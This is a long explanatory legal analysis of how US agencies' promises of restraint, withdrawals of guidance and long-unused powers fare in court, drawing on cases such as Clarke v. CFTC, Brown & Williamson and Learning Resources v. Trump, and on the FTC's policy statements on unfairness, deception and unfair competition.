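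*Wages* weakens chip exporters' reliance argument after the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. They had relied on the announcement for months rather than decades, and it was a statement about enforcement. They could answer that the department had told its staff not to enforce the rule against anyone, which is closer to a safe harbour than FDA's list of priorities was.

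A company that wins on this ground usually gets a second decision from the agency rather than lasting immunity. The argument is most useful against decisions the agency makes itself, such as imposing a fine or withdrawing a permission. If the agency sues instead, the company ordinarily cannot get the case dismissed by arguing that the agency poorly explained its decision to sue. The court will decide for itself whether the company broke the law, and fair notice becomes the more important defence.

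### Challenging the withdrawal of a no-action letter

In *Clarke v. CFTC*, people who had relied on a promise challenged its withdrawal before the agency had brought any enforcement case. The promise concerned PredictIt, an online market that Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand launched for trading on political events such as elections. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) normally requires such markets to register, but in 2014 one of its divisions sent the university a no-action letter letting PredictIt operate without registering. The university had proposed a small non-profit market for research, with an $850 limit on each trader's investment and no more than 5,000 traders in each contract. The division reserved the right to change or end the arrangement at its discretion.

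In August 2022 the division withdrew the letter. It said the university had not complied with the letter's terms, but did not identify which ones. It also said PredictIt should close its remaining contracts by 15 February 2023. Traders, academics and companies that helped run the market sued, but the university did not.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them by two votes to one in *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023). The CFTC had argued that courts could not review the withdrawal, just as they ordinarily cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, under *Heckler v. Chaney*. The majority held that deciding whether to prosecute is different from withdrawing a document on which the recipient "may rely" under the CFTC's own regulations. It also treated the letter as a licence, because the Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence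 to include any "form of permission".

The majority then found the withdrawal likely arbitrary, because the division had given no reasons for its accusation or for rejecting milder measures. The division tried to correct this in March 2023, after the court had heard argument, with a new letter alleging, among other things, that the university had let a for-profit company run the market. The majority refused to accept reasons supplied so late. It added that the division should have given the university a chance to comply, as the act generally requires before an agency withdraws a licence.

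The challengers won only a preliminary injunction, which kept the market open while their case continued. Judge James Ho, who cast the second vote for it, acknowledged that their theory conflicted with decisions of other appeals courts. He knew of no other appeals court that had treated a no-action letter, or the withdrawal of one, as a final decision open to review. He agreed to the injunction because he thought the question was close enough to justify it at that stage. Judge James Graves dissented, mainly because the letter expressed only one division's view and left the commission free to sue.

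Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* suggests that a decision by the full commission might have survived where the staff's second letter failed, because the commission would have been a new decision-maker. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts often decline to review even a policy statement until the agency applies it. The challengers in *Clarke* therefore got an unusually early hearing. The CFTC warned that such lawsuits would discourage agencies from issuing informal letters. The Fifth Circuit took the risk seriously but thought agencies also gain legitimacy by giving adequate reasons. If other courts follow *Clarke*, agencies may issue fewer letters, but companies may be able to rely more on the ones they receive.

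### Estoppel

Estoppel almost always fails against the federal government. In private disputes, it can stop people from going back on statements that others reasonably relied on to their detriment. If it worked against the government, it would be the ideal defence for a company, because it could defeat an enforcement case entirely, whatever the statute said.

In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a non-profit home care provider had asked the insurance company that handled its Medicare claims whether it could claim certain costs. The insurer said orally that it could, but the advice was wrong, and the government demanded repayment. The Supreme Court sided with the government because the provider had lost only money it was never entitled to and should not have relied on the insurer's oral advice. The Court also said that private parties cannot estop the government on the same terms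 as they can other litigants, because the public has an interest in seeing the law obeyed.

Charles Richmond, the retired Navy welder in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an outdated rule, and he earned too much and lost six months of benefits. The Supreme Court refused to order payment because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress directs. If mistaken advice could create a right to payment, officials could in effect spend money that Congress had not authorised. The Court also feared that agencies would give the public less advice if they had to pay for every mistake.

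The constitutional argument in *Richmond* concerns payments from the Treasury, so it does not directly apply to a company resisting a fine. The Court also left open whether estoppel could apply in other situations. But it observed that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed, and lower courts that leave the possibility open usually require deliberate misconduct by officials. A regulator that sincerely announces a lenient policy and later abandons it has not committed such misconduct. European and British courts are more willing to hold public bodies to clear assurances, under the doctrine of legitimate expectation.

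Due process also sometimes protects people who relied on what officials told them. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and Ohio then convicted them of contempt for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned convictions obtained this way because the state could not punish people for doing what its own officials had told them they had a right to do. The court in *PHH* applied much the same idea to a regulator's demand for money.

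### A defence written by Congress

Congress can give reliance far more weight than the courts do. In 1946 the Supreme Court exposed employers to large claims for unpaid time spent on tasks such as walking to workstations. Congress responded with the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, which limited those claims and gave employers a defence based on reliance.

The defence applies to claims for unpaid minimum wages and overtime. An employer must prove that it acted in good faith, and that it followed and relied on a written ruling or interpretation from the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division. It can instead rely on that official's practice or enforcement policy towards its class of employers. The defence still covers what the employer had already done if the agency later withdraws its position or a court finds it invalid.

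A promise of restraint can qualify as an enforcement policy. The Code of Federal Regulations' section on "administrative practice or enforcement policy" (2023) defines the term as a course of conduct or policy that an agency has decided to follow in enforcing a statute. The agency may have announced the policy publicly and adopted it for a limited time or until a pending lawsuit ends. The policy can rest on considerations other than what the law means, so an employer can rely on a policy of leniency even if the agency never called the conduct lawful. A company claiming a lack of fair notice would struggle in that situation.

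The defence blocks workers' lawsuits as well as the government's, so an agency that adopts a generous policy towards employers can deprive employees of wages that the statute would otherwise have given them. The requirements of good faith and actual reliance limit this effect, since an employer that discovers the policy only after being sued cannot claim its protection.

### A worked example

Suppose a statute bans unfair charges and allows an agency to seek fines and orders to stop the charges. On 1 March 2022 the agency publishes a statement that it considers a booking fee lawful if companies disclose it. A company starts charging the fee on 1 June 2022. On 1 July 2025 the agency withdraws the statement, explaining that customers do not notice the disclosures. The company keeps charging the fee, and the agency sues on 1 February 2026.

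The table assumes that a court agrees with the agency that the fee is unfair. It shows how the result would change if the 2022 statement had called the fee unlawful but promised not to pursue it, and if the statute contained a defence like the one in the Portal-to-Portal Act.

| Company's conduct | Agency had called the fee lawful | Agency had only promised not to pursue it | Agency had only promised not to pursue it, and the statute has a reliance defence |
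|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the fee from 1 June 2022 and stops when the agency withdraws the statement | Neither | Fine possible, but no order unless the company seems likely to resume | Neither |
| Continues from 1 July 2025 to 1 February 2026 | Fine for this period and an order to stop | Fine for this period and an order to stop | Fine for this period and an order to stop |

If the company continues the charges after 1 July 2025, it risks an order but keeps its protection for the earlier period. Under *Fox*, the agency should not be able to count the first three years of charges when it calculates the fine, or obtain a formal finding that those charges were violations. The company might also argue that it needed a few weeks to change its billing system. The agency could avoid that dispute by announcing in advance the date the withdrawal takes effect.

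The agency could also have sued in 2024, while the statement was still in force. Because a policy statement does not bind the agency, it could have asked a court to order the company to stop charging the fee. Fair notice would have protected the company only from a fine. Few agencies would want to bring such a case, because they would have to argue against their own published position.

If the agency had withdrawn the statement without giving reasons, the company could have challenged the withdrawal, and the result after 1 July 2025 could have been different. The company would have had a weaker case than PredictIt's supporters, because it held no letter addressed to it and had relied on the statement for only about three years. If it won, a court might restore the statement until the agency produced a better explanation, and the agency would have difficulty obtaining a fine for the months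 in between.

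## Whether a power shrinks when it goes unused

Fair notice and reliance mostly protect what a company did before an agency changed its position. To stop the agency from acting in the future, a company may argue that the agency never had the power and cite the agency's past restraint as evidence. In such a case, the agency says that it lacks a power or leaves it unused. Congress passes laws and companies build businesses on the assumption that the agency will stay out. When the agency tries to use the power decades later, a court concludes from this history that Congress never granted it.

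When a company argues that an agency lacks a power because it has long left that power unused, the company is claiming that the statute was always narrower than the agency now thinks, not that disuse repealed it. But agencies hold back for many reasons, including a shortage of money, so long disuse does not by itself show that the agency lacks the power.

### Tobacco

The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). Federal law defines drugs and devices to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". In 1996 the FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes and smokeless tobacco were devices for delivering it. It issued rules that barred sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the identification of customers under 27, and restricted advertising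 that might reach children. Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued.

For most of the twentieth century, FDA said that it could regulate a tobacco product only if the seller claimed a medical benefit. In the 1950s it acted on that basis against one brand of cigarettes advertised as preventing respiratory disease and another sold as a slimming aid. Its officials told Congress in 1965 and again in 1972 that it had no jurisdiction over ordinary cigarettes. When the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health petitioned it to regulate cigarettes in 1977, FDA refused. It defended the refusal in court partly by citing its repeated statements to Congress that it lacked jurisdiction.

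Between 1965 and 1992, Congress passed six laws on tobacco and health, none of which gave the FDA authority over tobacco. The laws required warnings on cigarette packets, banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, and later extended similar rules to smokeless tobacco. They also made some federal grants depend on whether states banned sales to minors.

The Court ruled against FDA, five to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion began with the structure of the statute. FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and the statute did not allow it to leave an unsafe device on the market. If tobacco products were devices, FDA would have had to ban them, but Congress had clearly chosen to keep them legal. This argument did not depend on FDA's past statements.

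O'Connor then turned to the six laws. Congress had passed them knowing of FDA's repeated denials, she wrote, and had "effectively ratified" FDA's position. The denials mattered because they showed that Congress, when it legislated, believed FDA had no role unless Congress gave it one. She did not count FDA's change of position alone against it, since an agency may change its reading of a statute. Nor did she rely on Congress's rejection of bills that would have given FDA authority over tobacco.

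Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the statutory definition covered nicotine. He argued that the six laws were just as consistent with Congress leaving FDA's authority open. FDA also had reasons for changing its position, including an administration more willing to regulate and new evidence that manufacturers knew about nicotine's effects and designed their products around them.

FDA might have lost even if it had never denied its authority, because the argument about a ban did not depend on those denials. But without them, the six laws would have shown only that Congress had chosen to regulate some aspects of tobacco itself. Congress did not expressly grant FDA the power until 2009, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. FDA's later decisions on e-cigarettes, including those in *Wages*, relied on that grant.

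### What courts infer from silence

FDA had denied its power openly, but courts have also drawn conclusions from an agency's silence. In *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), the FTC tried to stop an Illinois candy maker from selling packs that involved chance within Illinois. The FTC Act then banned unfair methods of competition "in commerce", which meant trade across state lines. The FTC argued that local sales of these packs hurt competitors from other states, who could not use the same gimmick.

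The Supreme Court rejected this reading, partly because the FTC had not claimed such a power in about 25 years. Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that an agency cannot lose authority through lack of use. But he wrote that when officials who would have been alert to use a power never claimed it, that was evidence that Congress had not granted it. In 1975, Congress extended the ban to practices "affecting commerce."

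The Labor Department's silence counted against it in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012). Drug companies employed about 90,000 representatives to visit doctors and encourage them to prescribe particular medicines. For decades the companies had treated the representatives as outside salesmen, whom federal law exempts from overtime pay. The department did not object until 2009, when it argued in a court brief that the representatives did not qualify because they did not sell anything. Two former SmithKline representatives sued for overtime, and the department supported them.

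The Court refused to defer to the department's interpretation. It was concerned that companies could face large claims for conduct they had no reason to think unlawful. It also thought the most plausible explanation for the department's "very lengthy period of conspicuous inaction" was that the department had not considered the practice illegal. The Court then interpreted the law itself and ruled for SmithKline by five votes to four.

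Disuse can count for more when the claimed power is very large. Under the major questions doctrine, which grew partly out of the tobacco case, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered a 2015 EPA plan that would have cut carbon emissions partly by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The EPA had used the relevant provision only a few times since 1970, and the majority found that it had always based its limits on measures that made individual plants run more cleanly. The Court treated this history as one reason to doubt that Congress had authorised the plan.

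Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that Congress uses broad language so that agencies can respond to new problems. If she is right, an agency may leave a power unused for decades because no problem has yet required it.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made an agency's history more important in ordinary cases too. For forty years, courts had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the agency had changed its mind. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. It said an agency's reading could still be useful evidence, especially if the agency had adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and had kept to it since. An agency that claims a new power after long restraint will rarely meet either condition. If it used to deny it had the power, its opponents can present that denial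 as the consistent reading.

### The 2026 tariff decision

The Supreme Court relied on disuse again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports after declaring a national emergency. President Trump had used it to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for many of them. On 20 February the Court held, six to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs.

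Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains that the six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues applied it, and found it "telling" that no President had used the act to impose tariffs in half a century. Kagan and two others thought the ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. But all six joined a later passage in which Roberts, citing *Bunte Brothers*, called the fact that no earlier President had claimed the power "strong evidence" that it did not exist. A company can therefore argue that disuse counts against a power, even to judges who dislike the major questions doctrine.

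The silence was informative because Presidents had had many chances to claim the power. They had regularly used the act for other purposes, such as blocking diamond imports from rebels in Sierra Leone. When they wanted tariffs on products such as car tyres and washing machines, they relied on other statutes.

But disuse only supported a conclusion the Court had already reached on other grounds. Roberts had pointed out that the act never mentions tariffs or duties, and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. The Court would probably have ruled the same way even if it had ignored the history. No President had promised not to use the act for tariffs, so the justices had no published commitment to weigh.

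### Powers that lie dormant

An agency facing this argument can cite *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered 20 salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing and marketing practices. An appeals court enforced the order, the companies reported how they were complying, and the FTC took no further action for about four years. In 1947 it demanded new and much more detailed reports. Morton and International Salt refused to supply the details, and the government sued each of them for $100 a day.

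The FTC relied on Section 6 of its statute, which lets it require companies to file special reports about their business. It had never used the section to check whether companies were obeying an order. Earlier statements by the FTC and its officials gave some support to the companies' narrower reading of the section.

The Supreme Court ruled for the FTC without dissent. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that long disuse may call for close scrutiny of whether a power exists, but that powers Congress has granted "are not lost by being allowed to lie dormant". He noted that agencies sometimes leave unquestioned powers unused because they lack funds or have more urgent work.

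The Court applied the same principle in *Morton Salt* and *Bunte Brothers*, using the agency's history only to help decide what Congress had granted. The different results are largely explained by the wording of the statute. Section 6 allowed the FTC to demand reports on a company's "business, conduct, practices", which easily covered compliance with an order. In *Bunte Brothers*, the phrase "in commerce" did not easily cover sales within Illinois. The FTC was also asking for much less in *Morton Salt* than the government was in the tariff case. An agency's past restraint is therefore most likely to count against it when the statute is vague and the power it claims is large.

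### Laboratory-developed tests

FDA's dispute with clinical laboratories helps separate the effect of restraint from the effect of the statute's text, because FDA held back for decades without denying its power. A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a laboratory designs and performs itself. FDA had long maintained that it could regulate these tests as medical devices but had chosen not to, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*. Laboratories disputed this claim and pointed out that FDA had not made it publicly until 1992, although Congress had expanded the agency's authority over devices in 1976.

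In May 2024 FDA issued a rule that classified the tests as devices and phased in its requirements over four years. The agency had received more than 6,500 comments on its proposal, many challenging its authority. A laboratory trade association and a professional society sued. On 31 March 2025, before the first requirements took effect, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal trial court in eastern Texas vacated the rule. Papagiannopoulos writes in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that the decision has sweeping implications for laboratories and the patients who depend on them.

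Jordan relied mainly on the statute's text, which defines a device as an instrument, machine, reagent or similar article. He read this to mean a physical product. In his view, a laboratory-developed test is a service that professionals perform, even if they use devices to do so. He also relied on a separate 1988 law that sets quality standards for clinical laboratories and that another health agency administers.

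FDA's restraint affected when a court heard the argument about physical products, but it did not create the argument. A laboratory could have made it in 1977, and a judge who agreed with Jordan would have ruled against FDA then too. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) counts the ruling among the first on an FDA rule after *Loper Bright*. If FDA had issued its rule in the 1990s, a judge who found the definition ambiguous would have had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency. FDA's long restraint also let laboratories build a large business in tests it had never reviewed, which made the rule more expensive and gave more of them a reason to fight it.

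FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulation, so no appeals court has reviewed Jordan's reasoning. But trying to use the power left FDA worse off than continued restraint would have. Before its claim to that power was tested in court, FDA could make some use of it. In 2019, for example, it sent a warning letter to Inova Genomics Laboratory in Virginia over genetic tests that the laboratory claimed could predict how patients would respond to medicines. A laboratory that received such a letter now could cite Jordan's decision in response.

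### Declining to use a power and denying that it exists

An agency that holds back can say that it has a power but is choosing not to use it, as FDA did with laboratory tests, or that it has no such power, as FDA did with tobacco. Companies may notice little difference at first, since the agency leaves them alone either way, but the difference becomes important when the agency wants to act.

An agency that says it is choosing not to act gives courts an explanation for its inaction. The Labor Department gave none in *Christopher*, so the Court supplied its own. Suppose the department had announced in 1990 that drug representatives were entitled to overtime, but that it would concentrate on employers who paid less than the minimum wage. The Court could hardly have concluded that the department thought the industry's practice was lawful. A published promise of restraint can therefore preserve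 a power better than silence, provided the agency clearly claims the power while declining to use it.

An agency that denies having a power is making a claim about what the law means. If it later changes its mind, it must argue against its own legal analysis, and Congress may have passed laws relying on that analysis in the meantime. Agencies may still be tempted to deny a power because they can then tell people who want action to ask Congress, rather than having to defend a choice not to act.

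An agency's recent denial that it has a power weakens that power much less than an old denial does. In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, mainly because it said, citing the tobacco decision, that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to do so. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the act did cover greenhouse gases. The Court distinguished the tobacco case partly because the EPA had never denied the power before 2003 and had affirmed it in 1998. Congress had also passed no laws that conflicted with EPA regulation of these gases.

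Many statements of restraint fall between choosing not to use a power and denying that the power exists. An agency may say that it will leave some conduct alone because the conduct does not meet its understanding of a statutory term such as "unfair" or "device". That explanation describes a limit on the statute as well as on the agency's plans, and a company can later quote it against the agency. The Commerce Department avoided this problem when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, because it criticised the rule as bad policy but did not deny that it had the legal authority to issue it.

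Congress can turn an agency's voluntary limit into a legal one, however carefully the agency worded it. In 1994, for example, Congress wrote the core of the FTC's policy statement on unfairness into the FTC Act.

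## How the Federal Trade Commission has limited its own powers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices and, separately, unfair methods of competition. Congress left both bans vague, and since 1980 the FTC has published several statements limiting how it will use each of them. Congress partly wrote one of these, the unfairness statement, into law in 1994. Two of the limits have lasted more than forty years, but a new majority at the FTC withdrew another within weeks of taking over.

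### Unfairness and advertising to children

In 1964, while writing a rule on cigarette advertising, the FTC listed three things it considered when deciding whether a practice was unfair: whether it injured consumers, whether it offended public policy, and whether it was immoral or unscrupulous. The Supreme Court quoted the list with apparent approval in 1972 but did not explain how to weigh the items, and the FTC came to treat any one of them as enough to make a practice unfair. J. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau in the early 2000s, argued that the agency then proposed rules with little regard for whether consumers had been injured. One proposed rule would have required advertisers of non-prescription medicines to use only the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels.

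The most damaging proposal came in 1978, when FTC staff sought to ban television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that it was selling them something, and advertising of the most sugary foods to older children. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls a *Washington Post* editorial warning that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Congress refused to fund the FTC, closing it for several days, and then barred it from basing new advertising rules on unfairness. The FTC Improvements Act of 1980 also added steps to the agency's rulemaking. Wilson and Phillips, two later commissioners, attributed these steps to a backlash against the agency's sweeping plans.

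In June 1980 Senators Wendell Ford and John Danforth told the FTC that a Senate subcommittee was planning hearings on unfairness. They asked whether Congress should limit the agency to false or deceptive advertising. All five commissioners signed the reply that December, including the chairman, Michael Pertschuk, under whom the agency had proposed the children's rule. In it the FTC said that an injury to consumers makes a practice unfair only if it passes three tests:

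1. The injury is substantial. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional upset ordinarily does not either, but a small loss to each of many people can.
2. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. The FTC also considers what a remedy would cost, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.
3. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury themselves.

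The commissioners also promised never to find a practice unfair solely because it was immoral or unscrupulous. They said the agency had never done so, and that such conduct would nearly always injure consumers or violate public policy anyway. But according to Beales, the FTC had partly justified the children's proposal by calling the advertising immoral and unscrupulous, so the agency gave up a ground it had used. The statement kept public policy as a separate ground in clear cases. In March 1982, under a new chairman, the FTC abandoned the public policy ground too, in a letter to two senators recommending that Congress define unfairness by statute.

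The FTC kept using its power to act against unfair practices. In 1984 it found that International Harvester had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors and catch fire. Accidents affected fewer than one tractor in 100,000, but the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost little, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger. Two years later it ruled against Orkin, a pest control company that had promised customers lifetime termite protection for a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee on 207,000 contracts. Each customer lost only about $7 a year, but Orkin took in more than $7.5 million.

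Until 1994, a new majority could have dropped the three-part test by a vote. That year Congress amended the FTC Act so that the agency has no authority to declare a practice unfair unless the practice meets the test, and cannot make public policy the primary basis for its decision.

The FTC then used its unfairness power far less than the new law allowed. Beales wrote that the agency almost entirely avoided unfairness in the 1990s and sometimes stretched deception to cover conduct that was harmful but not misleading. Late in the decade it revived unfairness to pursue companies that added unauthorised charges to telephone bills. Beales gave this account while defending his own bureau's wider use of unfairness, and he suggested that the reaction to past abuses had made the agency too cautious. The 1994 amendment may have added to that caution, but the FTC revived the power under the same statutory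 test.

The FTC permanently lost the option of condemning a practice on moral grounds or on public policy alone, but in return it may have kept its power over unfair practices. If Congress had confined it to deceptive advertising, the FTC could not have won the Orkin case or persuaded a federal appeals court in 2015 that unfairness could cover the hotel group Wyndham's poor data security. Nobody can know whether Congress would have gone that far without the 1980 statement, but senators had raised the possibility, and the FTC responded in the statement with a test that Congress later adopted.

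### The deception statement

The FTC (1983) issued its statement on deception in a letter to Representative John Dingell, whose committee had asked about its enforcement policy. Courts had let the agency act against advertisements with a tendency to deceive, even if they would have fooled only the most gullible readers. Under the new test, a claim or omission must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

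James Miller, an economist who became chairman in 1981, asked Congress to define deception more narrowly, but Congress did not. A policy statement later gave him much of what he wanted without legislation. Pertschuk, who was still a commissioner, and Patricia Bailey opposed the statement.

The FTC applied the test in 1984 in a case against Cliffdale Associates, which sold a device that supposedly saved petrol. In *Southwest Sunsites v. FTC* (1986), a federal appeals court observed that each part of the new test made a violation harder to prove. The statement was therefore a real concession, and it has lasted without an act of Congress. The FTC and the courts have applied the test in so many decisions that the FTC could no longer restore the old standard just by voting to withdraw the letter. But the test is still broad enough that in July 2026 the FTC proposed using it against AI developers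 that steer their models' answers in ways users do not expect.

### Merger conditions and money

The FTC has also limited what it asks for after finding a problem. Before 1995 it routinely made companies that settled merger cases seek its approval for future deals in the same market, or at least give it advance notice. In a 1995 policy statement, it ended the routine use of both conditions. The commissioners voted along party lines to rescind that statement in July 2021, according to Free State Foundation's *Commissioners Phillips, Wilson Object to FTC's Rescission of Policy Statement* (2021).

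In a 2003 statement, the FTC said it would seek money in competition cases only in exceptional circumstances. For decades, courts had read Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask a judge for an injunction, as also allowing orders to give up illegal profits or repay victims. The FTC had mostly used this power in consumer fraud cases. After it obtained $100 million from the drug maker Mylan in a competition case in 2000, companies wanted to know when it would do so again. The FTC said it would consider whether the violation was clear, whether it could reasonably calculate the amount, and whether other remedies, such as private lawsuits, would be enough.

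In July 2012 the commissioners voted four to one to withdraw the statement, saying it had encouraged an overly restrictive view of their options. Maureen Ohlhausen dissented because she thought they were discarding useful guidance without showing that it had held the agency back. Three years later the FTC reached a $1.2 billion settlement with the owner of Cephalon, a drug company that it accused of paying competitors to delay cheaper versions of its medicine.

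The FTC lost this power in 2021, when the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about payday loans, that Section 13(b) does not authorise orders to pay money. The decision rested on the statute's wording and structure, so the FTC would probably have lost even if it had never issued the 2003 statement. But for nine years the agency had held back from a remedy that courts were still willing to grant, and after 2021 it could not make up for those years.

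### The 2015 principles

The FTC waited until 2015 to issue general guidance on unfair methods of competition, a century after Congress banned them. Until the late 1970s it brought many cases that did not rest on the Sherman Act or Clayton Act, the two main antitrust statutes. Then it lost three such cases in the appeals courts. In 1980 one court overturned an order against a publisher of airline schedules that had given commuter airlines worse listings than large carriers, and another overturned an order against plywood producers over the way they charged for freight. In 1984 a third court rejected a case against makers of petrol additives whose pricing practices made it easier to avoid competing, though they had not agreed to do so.

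Later commissioners disagreed about what these defeats meant. Lina Khan, in *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, acknowledged that they had made the agency's leaders more cautious but argued that none had narrowed the reach of Section 5, because the FTC had failed to prove its facts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, emphasises in *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) that the courts also wanted clear criteria that businesses could follow. The additives decision supports the Chamber. The court accepted that Section 5 goes further than the other antitrust laws, but required the FTC to show something more, such as collusive or coercive conduct, or conduct with no independent legitimate reason.

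By 2015 the agency had held a public workshop on the question, and both business groups and commissioners had asked for guidance. The principles the FTC (2015) adopted took up less than a page. The agency would evaluate conduct under a framework "similar to the rule of reason", the test courts use under the Sherman Act to weigh a practice's harm to competition against its business justifications. Edith Ramirez, then the chair, said the aim was to reaffirm the principles the agency already followed, and that it was already using its standalone power in a far narrower class of cases than it had for most of the twentieth century.

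Ohlhausen, who dissented, feared the principles would lead to more enforcement. She thought they were so loose that the FTC could revive the theories it had lost on in the 1980s. She pointed out that the agency's earlier statements on unfairness and deception had discussed past cases and given examples, and she quoted Beales's judgment that each had "narrowed the range of the Commission's discretion."

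### Whether the FTC had abandoned a duty

Khan became chair in June 2021, and the commissioners voted to rescind the principles on 1 July. In the FTC's *Statement of the Commission on the Withdrawal of the Statement* (2021), the majority argued that the principles "abrogated" a duty that Congress had imposed, because the FTC Act directs the agency to prevent unfair methods of competition, including those that other antitrust laws miss. Congress had passed the act partly out of frustration with the rule of reason, which made it hard to predict what courts would condemn. The majority thought that bringing that test back into Section 5 undid the choice Congress had made.

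The majority also found a contradiction in the principles, which required likely harm under something close to the rule of reason but discouraged standalone cases where the Sherman or Clayton Act was sufficient. Almost any conduct that failed the rule of reason would already violate one of those acts, so almost the only cases left were invitations to collude, in which one company proposes price fixing and the other refuses.

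*Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (2021) replied that the principles expressly recognised that Section 5 goes beyond the other statutes. The FTC had said only that it would be "less likely" to bring a standalone case where those statutes were enough, and the two commissioners thought no reasonable reader could take this as a surrender of the power. They were more worried that the majority had rescinded the only general guidance on Section 5 and promised only to consider replacing it, which left businesses unable to tell what the agency would treat as unlawful. *Comments for July 1 Open Commission Meeting* (2021), from the technology think tank TechFreedom, had warned that without the principles Section 5's ban might be vague enough to raise constitutional problems.

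The dissenters had the better argument about the phrase "less likely", which left the FTC free to act. The majority's argument against the rule of reason was stronger. When the FTC said that it would challenge only conduct likely to harm competition on balance, it was interpreting the word "unfair" as well as setting priorities. Courts give agencies wide freedom over priorities, but an agency that reads a statute too narrowly has made a legal mistake. No court had ruled on whether the principles were such a mistake, because nobody had tested them in court.

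At the 1 July meeting, the majority also simplified the procedure for making consumer protection rules by dropping requirements that Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter called "self-imposed", according to Kelley Drye's *Chopra, Khan, Slaughter Take Control of the Federal Trade Commission*.

### Case counts before and after 2015

If the principles suppressed standalone cases, the FTC should have brought fewer of them after August 2015 than before. Apart from invitations to collude, the 2021 majority counted only one, a January 2017 lawsuit against Qualcomm, which makes chips for mobile phones, and even in that case the FTC relied mainly on the Sherman Act. The table compares that case with standalone cases from the preceding years that Ohlhausen and the Chamber mention.

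| Period | Invitations to collude | Other standalone cases |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to July 2015 | U-Haul (2010), Sigma (2012) | Negotiated Data Solutions (2008), Intel (2009), Bosch (2012), Google and Motorola (2013) |
| August 2015 to June 2021 | Step N Grip (2015), Drug Testing Compliance Group (2016), Fortiline (2016), Oregon Lithoprint (2018) | Qualcomm (2017) |

The FTC kept pursuing invitations to collude. In the other column, the count fell from four cases in about seven and a half years to one in nearly six. At the earlier rate, the FTC would have brought about three in the second period. Counts this small vary a good deal by chance, and even with an average of three, the FTC would bring one or none in nearly a fifth of such periods. The earlier list may also be missing cases, which would make the real decline larger.

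The much bigger decline came in the 1980s. Khan dated the FTC's retreat from standalone cases to that decade and called the 2015 principles the "full retreat". The 2021 majority said the principles had "doubled down" on a longstanding failure. Ramirez's remark that the agency was already using the power narrowly fits this history. The principles probably recorded a retreat that had begun thirty years earlier, and may have extended it slightly. They did not produce the surge of cases Ohlhausen had predicted.

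In January 2023, eight weeks after replacing the 2015 principles, the FTC announced standalone cases against three companies over noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining or starting a competing business. These cases do not establish that the principles had restrained the agency, because the commissioners who removed them also wanted more cases and controlled which ones the agency brought. They might have brought these cases even with the principles in place, since nothing in the principles prevented a majority from voting to sue.

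### The 2022 statement

The FTC adopted a replacement statement on 10 November 2022 by three votes to one, after more than sixteen months without general guidance. It rejected the rule of reason as the test for standalone cases. Under the new statement, a company uses an unfair method if it goes beyond competition on the merits, for example by coercing or exploiting others, in a way that tends to harm competitive conditions. The statement does not require the FTC to define a market or prove that the company dominates it. Wilson, the only dissenter, called this an "unbounded" reading of Section 5. Khan answered that the statement drew on about 180 judicial opinions, including some from cases the agency had lost.

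Republicans have controlled the FTC since 2025 but have not withdrawn the statement. In April 2026, the Chamber found it remarkable that the statement was still in effect. Mondaq's *Old Debates Die Hard*, published in September 2026, reports that it "remains formally on the books" and that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has neither endorsed nor rejected it.

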